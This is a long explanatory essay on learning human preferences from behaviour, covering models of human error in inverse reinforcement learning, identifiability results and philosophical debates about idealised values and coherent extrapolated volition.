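Armstrong hopes to apply this approach to people through what he calls partial preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes these as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. Newman might imagine himself in hospital after a heart attack and label that outcome bad. Armstrong would collect and combine such judgements, guided by people's preferences about their own preferences.

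The commenter who had questioned Armstrong's use of shared assumptions saw the same problem here, arguing that if partial preferences are just what a person prefers at a given moment, the impossibility theorem applies to them unchanged. Armstrong answered that he was defining them by what happens inside people's minds, where they build models of real or imagined situations and label parts of them as better or worse. Two people with identical policies could have different models and different labels, so the theorem doesn't apply. He acknowledged that he was still making the normative assumption that these labels, once combined, correspond to what the person actually prefers.

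The commenter found this definition usefully specific but still saw an identification problem. When I think about you, my mental model of you includes your likes and dislikes. An observer who collected every label in my brain would have to know that those labels represent your preferences rather than mine. She would also have to decide whether a reflex expresses a value. Armstrong thought it doesn't, although a person's attitude to her own reflexes might.

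They also disagreed about whether these labels would be useful to a system that knows more than the person does. The commenter worried that if someone's picture of engineering is wrong, a system that adopted it along with the labels would be wrong too. Armstrong answered that the labels apply to broad categories. Someone who thinks "if a person is drowning, I should help" cares mainly that the person gets help, so the system could use technology she has never imagined. Her preference is strong in clear cases like this and weaker in borderline ones.

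Nobody can yet read such models from a brain. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to do so within ten years, and Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was closer to science fiction for now. The commenter was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning human values.

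## Inferring preferences with explicit models of human error

An observer without access to a person's mental models must assume something about how people err before she can separate goals from errors. The impossibility result applies to an observer who allows every planner. If she allows only a small family of them, such as planners that overvalue the near future to some unknown degree, behaviour can be evidence against some reward functions. She works out how people with many different combinations of preferences and weaknesses would act, then gives most weight to the combinations that make the observed behaviour likely.

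### Temptation and false beliefs on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how to infer the preferences of agents with two weaknesses, hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. They describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, its type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated), how steeply it discounts (k), and how reliably it picks the best action (α). An outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its utility. The agent is Boltzmann-rational about these discounted utilities, with α in place of β.

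When predicting its own later choices, a naive agent keeps measuring delays from today, while a sophisticated agent measures them from the time of each choice.

If θ stands for the whole description, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

Evans and colleagues initially assign equal probability to every value in a limited range, then use a computer to try the combinations on a grid. This produces a joint probability distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases.

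In the main example, a man sets out for lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of the same doughnut shop. He ignores the nearer branch and walks towards the café, but turns into the farther branch on the way. His route makes no sense if he simply wanted a doughnut or simply wanted the café.

Suppose the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the farther branch is 5, and the café is 7. A doughnut is worth 10 to him, lunch at the café is worth 19, and k is 1.

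| Position | Nearer branch | Farther branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 19/8 ≈ 2.38 |
| One step from the farther branch | – | 10/2 = 5 | 19/4 = 4.75 |

A naive Newman therefore sets off for the café but gives in when he reaches the doughnut shop. An observer who knew k and the value of a doughnut could conclude that he values the café at more than 16, because otherwise he would have gone to the nearer branch, and at less than 20, because otherwise he would have walked on. If k were 3, the range would be about 17 to 25. If k were 0.2 or less, no utilities would produce this walk, and the observer would have to attribute it to noise.

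A sophisticated Newman foresees the problem. If an 8-step route avoids both branches, the café is still worth 19/9 ≈ 2.11 to him, so he takes that route and gets his vegetarian lunch. But the observer might instead explain the detour by a noodle shop along the way that Newman didn't know was closed that day. The detour is evidence that he loves noodles if he firmly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about his taste for noodles if he knew it was closed.

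In another example, the agent eats doughnuts on two walks out of three and reaches the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. When the model left out time inconsistency, a preference for doughnuts came out as more likely, and the café visit could be explained only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements. When 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the café, they gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who didn't have that evidence, more often mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference. The calculation also ranked temptation lower without the evidence, because temptation explains the walks only within a narrow range of utilities. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% inferred a preference for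 the café.

That last figure is close to the calculated 59%, but its margin of error was 7 points, so it is also compatible with an even split. Since the walkers were imaginary, nobody could check whether the judges were right. The experiments test whether the calculation reproduces the assumptions people share about one another. The calculation itself treats the undiscounted utilities as what the walker prefers. Someone who sided with Ben's preferences on day 3 over those on day 0 would reject that assumption.

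### Learning the errors from data

Assuming the wrong bias can lead to absurd conclusions about a person's preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who models her as a hyperbolic discounter might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

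Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrators' weaknesses instead of assuming them. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards. There were six types: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, and either overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all. A neural network built to imitate planning took a maze and its rewards as input and produced a policy. The researchers adjusted the network to match a demonstrator, and adjusted the rewards until the network's policy matched what the demonstrator did.

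They had to assume that a demonstrator planned in the same way in similar mazes. They also needed either known rewards (here for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations) or a nearly optimal planner to start from. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that one could collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann-rational | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, start near optimal |
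|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated a planner, and this reduced performance by more than learning improved it. With an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator was 98.1%.

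Without the nearly optimal start or any known rewards, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator's moves in rearranged mazes, getting 72% right when the others got at most 64%. As the impossibility result would suggest, it could predict behaviour well while learning almost nothing useful about the goal.

### When mistakes reveal more than success

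If the observer does know the weakness, it can be an advantage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measure how much an agent's policy reveals by the mutual information

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ)).

Here θ is the unknown reward, d is the planner, and H is the observer's uncertainty, before and after seeing the policy.

Their proof uses a single choice between an option worth θ, which could be any whole number from 1 to n, and an option worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first option, so its policy is the same for every θ and reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for each θ. If β is 1, that probability is 73% when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. If θ has eight equally likely values, the rational policy provides 0 bits of information about it, while the noisy policy provides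 all 3. The same reasoning let an observer compare Ana's and Ben's love of cycling.

The theorem assumes the observer knows the agent's exact policy. In practice she would need a very long record of its choices to tell a θ of 7 from a θ of 8, since the agent errs about 9 times in 10,000 when θ is 7 and about 3 times when θ is 8.

Random noise isn't the only informative weakness. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds, including short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an illusion of control, in three settings:

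- In 20 randomly generated environments with ten states each, the observer had to pick out the true reward function from 64. Given enough data, every weakness except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting that made this easier than with a rational agent. Optimism helped most.
- In a small grid with a hole and two rewards, a rational agent always walked round the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth 1, and so revealed its value.
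- In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane of slower traffic, and the observer wanted to know which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

In the driving task, an observer who learned the weight exactly would have gained ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer gained 0.70 from drivers with a horizon of three steps, 0.56 from those with five and only 0.004 from those with seven.

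These comparisons use the setting of each weakness that most helps inference, and some other settings made inference worse. The observer also has a correct model of the agent's planner. Still, the results undermine the idea that rational behaviour is always the best evidence of what an agent values. The ideal agent's advantage is that its planner is easy to describe. An observer with an equally exact description of a person's planner might learn more from the person.

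The form of a person's mistakes matters as much as whether she makes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a viewer who is still finding out which films she likes. If an observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. He can do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her last choice is the best one. If he can assume that her choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, he can also learn the sizes of the differences between options.

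### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues also ran the inference with the wrong planner. Treating a systematically biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could leave the observer worse off than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her initial guess. In the grid, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see the larger one. An observer who assumes it weighed both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good. An approximate model of the bias often avoided the worst errors. Knowing that an agent was short-sighted helped even when the observer was wrong about the degree or exact form of its short-sightedness.

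How closely a model must match the person depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The formula for Ben's cycling shows how. If he cycles on 99% of days, the inferred difference between cycling and the bus is 4.6, and if he cycles on 99.99%, it is 9.2. A bias that changes his behaviour by less than one percentage point therefore doubles the inferred difference, which grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100. Under some further assumptions, Hong and Bhatia show that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models would reliably help.

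An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a flashy package because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, her choice is the worst for her true reward among the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot moves its estimate towards the opposite of what she wants.

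The main danger for an observer who relies on the Boltzmann model is overestimating β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose cycling is worth 2 more than the bus to Ana, and she takes the bus once by mistake. If the observer assumes a β of 1, the probability of this mistake under her true preference is 12%. If the observer assumes a β of 5, it is less than 1 in 20,000, so a single mistake almost convinces the observer that she prefers the bus. Underestimating β only makes the observer slower to draw conclusions.

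Ghosal and colleagues therefore fit β to data. They assign people a goal and measure how often those people make mistakes in pursuing it. In simulations and a study with real participants, the fitted value gave better results than a default, even when the errors were systematic rather than random. The calibration works only if people adopt the assigned goal and are about as careful in pursuing it as they are with their own goals.

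### What a discounting model leaves open

Even with the correct model of a person's errors, an observer may be unable to determine what the person wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what an observer could learn about a hyperbolic discounter's preferences from its whole policy in one environment.

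Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it.

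Skalse and Abate give each type a noisy version. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that the observer can recover the reward function up to a form of potential shaping. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ, where Q is the value that the person, with her way of planning, attaches to action a in situation s. With ordinary discounting, one short formula yields all such changes and works in every environment. Here, the changes depend on the environment, and one has to calculate them backwards from the end. Skalse and Abate leave the exact answer for resolute agents open, because a resolute agent's choice in a situation can depend on when it gets there.

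This ambiguity does more harm than the ordinary kind. Suppose another person has a reward of 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else, so she gets no later benefit from exercise. If both people are noisy naive agents with β = 1, each buys the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time. But if we plan for each of them with a constant discount rate of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the first person and −1 to the second. A friend should push the first person to exercise and leave the second alone, but can't tell them apart from what they do at this gym.

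The general theorem covers nearly every environment in which choices affect what happens next and every episode ends. If two ways of discounting shrink a reward by different proportions over the first step, even unlimited data on a person's behaviour under one doesn't determine what they would do under the other. This also holds for resolute agents. An observer who wants to correct someone's impatience needs to know what that person would do under another way of discounting.

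The theorem concerns a single environment. If the observer could offer both people the benefits of exercise without the exercise, only the first would want them. Evans and colleagues reduced the ambiguity differently, by assuming that people get utility from restaurants, not from setting out towards them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most large applications still assume nearly rational choice. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is the kind of narrow task for which Christiano expected simple error models to be good enough.

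*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a more specific limit, attention. It assumes that a driver notices only some of the objects around her and plans perfectly for the scene she has noticed. She tends to notice whatever improves her driving enough to be worth the mental effort, but habit also affects what she notices, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice.

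In a simple driving task, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover the habits from the driving. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers tend to notice them whatever their habits. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't explain one driver who overlooked ice, even when given the true rewards and allowed to add a bonus for driving on ice, assume random errors and change the discount rate. The best-fitting model drove too erratically and sometimes missed the destination. A reward function as contrived as Newman's greedy one could still fit, so this shows only that natural-looking rewards can fail to explain behavior that a natural-looking bias explains.

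They then tested the method on 215 simulated drivers, using ten scenes of recorded traffic, and about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to estimate the habits. But they knew the rewards in advance and inferred only the biases, which is half of the problem. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

Some biases cannot be detected from a person's choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who learns by trial and error which of several options is best, while an observer sees only what she chooses. Suppose the options are restaurants and she remembers 40% of bad meals as good. A restaurant that serves good meals half the time will seem good to her 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. She will therefore choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if each restaurant really were as good as it seems to her. Biechy and colleagues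 prove that no method based on choices alone can tell these two customers apart better than a coin toss, however many choices it uses.

The result is better for confirmation bias, where a customer dismisses bad meals more often the surer she is that a restaurant is good. She may stay with an inferior restaurant forever. An observer who can interfere could arrange a run of bad meals at her favourite. An unbiased customer would eventually leave, while a sufficiently confident biased one would almost certainly stay. For any desired accuracy, the observer can calculate beforehand a finite number of bad meals that is enough to identify the bias. Whether an observer could detect the bias just by watching is an open question.

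### Evidence beyond single choices

An observer can also ask people what things are worth to them, but the answers may not match their choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines experiments that compare the share of people who choose the safer of two lotteries with the share whose stated valuations favour it. These shares can differ even if people have only one set of preferences. If 80% choose the safer lottery and 60% value it more highly, everyone could have the same preference but make more errors when naming a price than when choosing. In the Boltzmann model, a β of 1 for choices and 0.29 for valuations would produce these figures. But extra noise of this kind couldn't explain a result in which most people chose one lottery and most valued the other more highly.

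People's explanations can reveal differences in their values that their choices don't show. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), participants divide a fixed number of points among policy options and explain each choice in writing. The method treats each explanation as the set of values it mentions, and ranks a person's values using both the points and the explanations. For example, two residents might both give 60 of their 100 points to a local wind farm, one to help the climate and the other to get cheaper electricity. Although they gave it the same points, they would disagree about a wind farm that raised prices.

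This assumes that people mention the values that really moved them and that they had those values before anyone asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites psychological work suggesting that people sometimes form a preference while stating it. In such cases, there is no earlier preference for a model of their errors to recover.

The reasons also matter for prediction, which is the main point of de Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer values from other values. Miriam, who wanted to avoid the flu, valued being vaccinated at 1.5. An inverse reinforcement learning method applied to her clinic visit might record vaccination itself as rewarding. That fits her behavior, but the method would still predict that she would go if she learned she was already immune. An observer who knew why she wanted the vaccine would infer that its value to her had dropped to 0. A utility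 function can't express this difference, because it records how much she values each outcome but not which outcomes she values as a means to other outcomes. De Font-Reaulx suggests representing her values as a network in which each link represents her beliefs about what leads to what. An observer could then infer her dislike of flu from the clinic visit, and use that dislike to predict her probable view of a new drug.

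The network would also show where a value depends on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. An assistant could correctly infer his preferences, his beliefs and his error, and still have to decide whether to buy him cigarettes.

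## Whether an idealised person has a single set of values

An assistant who won't buy cigarettes for de Font-Reaulx's smoker can say that the smoker wouldn't want them if he knew what they were doing to his health. This defence is easiest to accept in Oesterheld's example of a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. She lacks only one fact, and hardly anyone would dispute what she'd choose once she learned it.

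Oesterheld then considers a harder case, the ethics of eating meat. Many people who find it acceptable might change their minds if they knew more about slaughterhouses, or about how closely animal minds resemble human ones. Others might do so only after hearing a moral argument, which needn't contain any new facts. Someone who wants to respect these people's values has to decide whether to go by the views they hold now or the views they could come to hold after learning more or hearing such an argument.

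Facts are easier to handle than moral arguments because the order in which a person learns them needn't matter. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Suppose Fred starts out thinking the two boxes are equally likely to contain it, then gets two independent clues. One is twice as likely to turn up if the diamond is in box B, and the other is three times as likely. He multiplies his odds by 2 and by 3, so they end at 6 to 1 in favour of box B whichever clue comes first, and he still wants the diamond. An ideal agent with a fixed utility function treats all information this way, so learning more changes its beliefs but never its goals. A moral argument, however, can change what a person wants for its own sake, and no rule like the multiplication of odds guarantees that she will end up with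 the same values whatever order she hears the arguments in.

People who propose idealising human values usually hope for two things at once: that the idealised person would be consistent, and that there would be only one such person. These are separate questions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She could become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, which would give one of three rankings:

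- onions > pineapple > mushrooms
- pineapple > mushrooms > onions
- mushrooms > onions > pineapple

Each ranking is consistent and differs from her current preferences by one change, so she has three equally close idealised versions. Another person might have only one idealised version, but with a gap in its preferences. This would happen if every possible course of reflection led her to the same state of mind, in which she still couldn't rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the panda.

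Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when a man would turn down a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He uses "spread" for cases where idealising a person has several possible and likely outcomes, and also for cases where only one outcome is possible but nobody can calculate it. In the second kind of case, there is a fact about what the idealised person would want, so her values could be determinate even if nobody can identify them.

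### What the proposals add to the actual person

According to full-information accounts, as Norlin (1995) explains them, a person's good is roughly what she would choose for her own life if she completely understood her situation and the different ways her life might go. She has to understand these lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Peter Railton adds that she must make no errors of reasoning, and he defines her good as what this idealised person would want her *actual* self to want. The distinction matters because the two have different needs. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a bus timetable, but she would want the actual Ana to look at one.

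The philosopher Michael Smith applies the idea to what a person has reason to do. His fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant, and has coherent desires. Smith expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in given circumstances. Railton's account doesn't need that agreement, since each person's good can depend on her own idealised self.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal that an extremely powerful AI system could safely pursue. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. For example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is in there, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was in that one. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, if he thought faster,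 see that he needed only three ropes and a teddy bear.

Being more the person one wishes to be is a larger change. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up this reason as an excuse. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's extrapolated desires. "Grown up further together" adds the influence that people would have had on one another, since nobody forms their values alone. The system should also count only the desires that people would want it to count, and act only where the extrapolations converge and people's wishes agree.

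All these proposals leave choices open, and the case against a single idealised person starts from those choices.

1. What the idealised person wants depends on the order in which she meets experiences and arguments.
2. It depends on which of the actual person's traits count as faults.
3. It depends on when reflection stops.
4. No neutral rule settles these choices.

Any one of the first three premises, together with the fourth, implies that a person can have several idealised versions that want different things.

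### The order of arguments

Oesterheld worries that people may lock into a position after hearing some arguments and resist the ones that come later. Suppose Ana starts out neutral and is offered the same four arguments in different orders, two for eating meat and two against. Each argument she hears moves her 2 points towards its side, and she stops listening once she is 3 points or more from neutral. If she hears both arguments in favour first, she ends at 4. If she hears both arguments against first, she ends at −4. If she hears one of each and then the other two, she ends at 0. Oesterheld concludes that a person whose views could lock in at more than one position may not be "uniquely idealizable".

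The order in which people consider moral cases affects their judgements even after years of practice in moral reasoning. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented hypothetical moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned the difference between harming somebody as a means and as a side effect, the difference between doing and allowing harm, and the role of luck in blame. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This second result matters more for idealisation, because people use general principles to correct their judgements about particular cases. If the principles depend on the order of the cases, reasoning from them can spread the effect instead of removing it.

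Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that a delay for reflection didn't reduce the effects of order or wording on people's judgments. They used the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save several, and a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on the issue, were no less affected.

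These experiments strongly suggest that neither training nor a pause is enough to make the order of the cases irrelevant. But a pause in an experiment is very different from the reflection that Railton and Yudkowsky have in mind, and a philosopher whose judgement shifts today may change it back tomorrow. An idealised person could also choose to go through the cases in several orders. The results therefore support the first premise, but they don't show that two very long courses of reflection would reach different conclusions.

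One could also reply, based on Ana's example, that an idealised person wouldn't lock in. If Ana kept listening, she would reach 0 whatever order she heard the arguments in. But this reply assumes that her firmness is a fault. Someone who has made a promise or joined a religious order may think it right to stop considering arguments for going back on that commitment. Whether idealisation should remove that trait is a question about the second premise.

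### The order of experiences

Experiences raise a similar problem. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no fully informed advisor could compare all the lives open to a person. As Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument, an advisor who doesn't live the possible lives may miss what only experience can teach. If she lives them one after another, her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones. For instance, somebody who remembers being a concert pianist can't find out what it is like to have never cared for music. She could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and getting all her memories back at the end. But she would then be judging those lives from a point of view that nobody had while living them, and her judgement might differ from the ones she made at the time.

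Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about personality. As Norlin explains her argument, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

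Several philosophers have replied to these arguments. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa doubts that one has to live a life to assess it, because knowing what something is like isn't the same as evaluating it. Gerald Beaulieu thinks that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate very different points of view. Stephen Campbell has the advisor compare lives two at a time and accepts a rough ranking, since people can compare ice cream flavours without perfect precision. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible.

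Gwern replies that Sobel demands an advisor who never makes mistakes. No method of making moral decisions could meet that standard, because some decisions might depend on a mathematical question that no procedure can answer. Rejecting the advisor on these grounds would therefore mean rejecting every other method too. This is a good reply for someone who consults the advisor as evidence. It is less help to a full-information account, on which the advisor's verdict is what *makes* a life good for someone. If two versions of the advisor disagree, neither can be mistaken, because their verdicts are supposed to determine what is good for that person.

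### Which traits count as faults

Removing Fred's hatred of Steve seems reasonable because Fred himself disapproves of it. In other cases the person doesn't disapprove of the trait that idealisation would change. Rosati imagines a woman who freely points out her friends' failings. Her advisor has to empathise with her friends to understand how this makes them feel, and so might want her to be more tactful. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what the advisor wants, just as a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. The advisor's empathy could be part of being fully informed, or it could be a new value added along with the information.

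Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers a related objection from Rosati, that full-information accounts can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Rosati thinks these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu counts the ideals among the motives. So if the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, the advisor's empathy draws on a motive she already has. This reply helps only if she has that wish.

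Oesterheld gives an example in which it is unclear whether there is a fault. Many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uncomfortable if their own daughter began to smoke it regularly. Psychologists have found that people generally think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. Even if the difference between someone's near and distant values is a bias that reflection would remove, it isn't obvious which values should change, because abstract thinking can leave out what matters in a situation, and concrete thinking gives more weight to things like social pressure. Oesterheld finds useful moral arguments of both kinds, and suspects that many people wouldn't want the difference removed.

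Even a change of mind that follows an argument can be suspect. Oesterheld mentions the extreme case of a scripture that hypnotises its readers. Nobody would want their values idealised by a process that made them read it, although they might be content with the result afterwards.

### When reflection stops

People are very far from having full information, which seems to be the natural end point of reflection. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what he would want an AI system's code to look like. Before Fred could answer, he would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that Fred would write different AIs in different possible futures, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of his later selves.

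He measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard it. At a medium distance, she would find it obvious after a long education. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks a friend should usually stay at the short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good.

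Limiting the information an idealised person has also creates difficulties. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account that required only the knowledge a person is *capable* of having. The advisor would then not have to be a chameleon. But a person who can learn only part of what there is to know could learn different parts, so the order in which she learns things may matter more. Don Loeb considered limiting the information to the science of the person's own day, but objected that her good would then depend implausibly on when she lived.

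### Why no neutral rule settles the choices

When people improve a procedure, they usually have something to check it against. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on Gwern's post, compares idealisation to looking after a watch. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery might make the watch show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would have no such reason to charge it. Likewise, on full-information accounts, the idealised person's wants are supposed to make things good for the actual person, so nobody can choose between two ways of idealising her by checking which better tracks what is good.

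Fred wants a diamond, and telling him where it is serves a goal he already has, so that choice isn't arbitrary. But when idealising someone means changing their goals, or deciding which of two conflicting goals should take priority, the person doing it needs normative assumptions, just as an observer of behaviour does.

Oesterheld warns that people who idealise someone else's values tend to drift towards their own views, because they know the arguments for their own position best and find them most convincing. He admits that he is tempted to think environmentalists would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they thought properly about evolution and the suffering of wild animals. An environmentalist could just as easily decide that Oesterheld would want to preserve nature, or spread it to other planets, if he took the time to appreciate its beauty. Seeing enough beautiful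 landscapes might change his mind, but he doesn't consider that a legitimate way to idealise him, because it would reinforce one side's case without adding new arguments or any balance. He also imagines a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son before all other children if they spent as much time with him as she has. She could be right, so correctly predicting what somebody *would* want isn't enough to make an idealisation legitimate.

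### Letting people choose how to be idealised

One way to avoid imposing an idealisation procedure on someone is to ask what she thinks of it. Oesterheld suggests that people have preferences about idealisation itself, and that others should respect those preferences. Most people would reject the mother's procedure and the hypnotic scripture. Yudkowsky similarly asks that a person's volition take into account only the desires she would want it to include.

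These preferences may also conflict. Newman might want an open-minded version of himself to decide how much his health matters, and also want that version never to stop caring about his health. Or a person may refuse to let certain questions arise. In Yudkowsky's example of what he calls muddle, Fred won't consider that box B might hold the diamond, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

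Newman's *idealised* preferences about idealisation can't settle which procedure to use, because we would have to idealise him first to know what they are. Suppose one procedure includes a year of eating excellent doughnuts, and he ends it convinced that pleasure matters more than a long life. He will probably approve of the procedure, since it taught him this. If another procedure includes a year of volunteering on a heart ward, he may end it just as convinced that health matters more, and approve of that procedure for the same reason, so both are acceptable to the person they produce.

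Yudkowsky faces the same problem on a larger scale. He wants to use a starting procedure to ask people which procedure they would prefer, and then replace it with that one. The programmers then don't have to get everything right the first time, but they do have to start with a definite procedure. He says that different reasonable starting points might all lead to essentially the same final procedure, or to different ones, each acceptable by its own standards, and he doesn't claim to know which. Oesterheld thinks his own suggestion solves the problem only in theory, because finding out which procedures distant agents would approve of seems very difficult.

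### Keeping only what the procedures agree on

Another reply is to accept the different idealised versions and rely on what they share. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that a runaway AI shouldn't turn everyone into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, Arbital recommends that an AI system prevent the paperclip outcome and let people choose their own toppings. If the wishes didn't agree even about the paperclips, Arbital recommends suspecting that somebody had chosen a bad way to extrapolate them. This is sensible, but it tests the procedure against a judgement that people had already made.

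Somebody also has to decide which procedures to include. Yudkowsky points out that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. The plant is easy to exclude, and the mother's procedure is nearly as easy, but the near and distant values are harder to decide on. Adding a procedure can shrink the set of conclusions on which all the procedures agree, but can't enlarge it. A very tolerant list might therefore leave no shared conclusions, while a very strict one would reflect the views of whoever drew it up.

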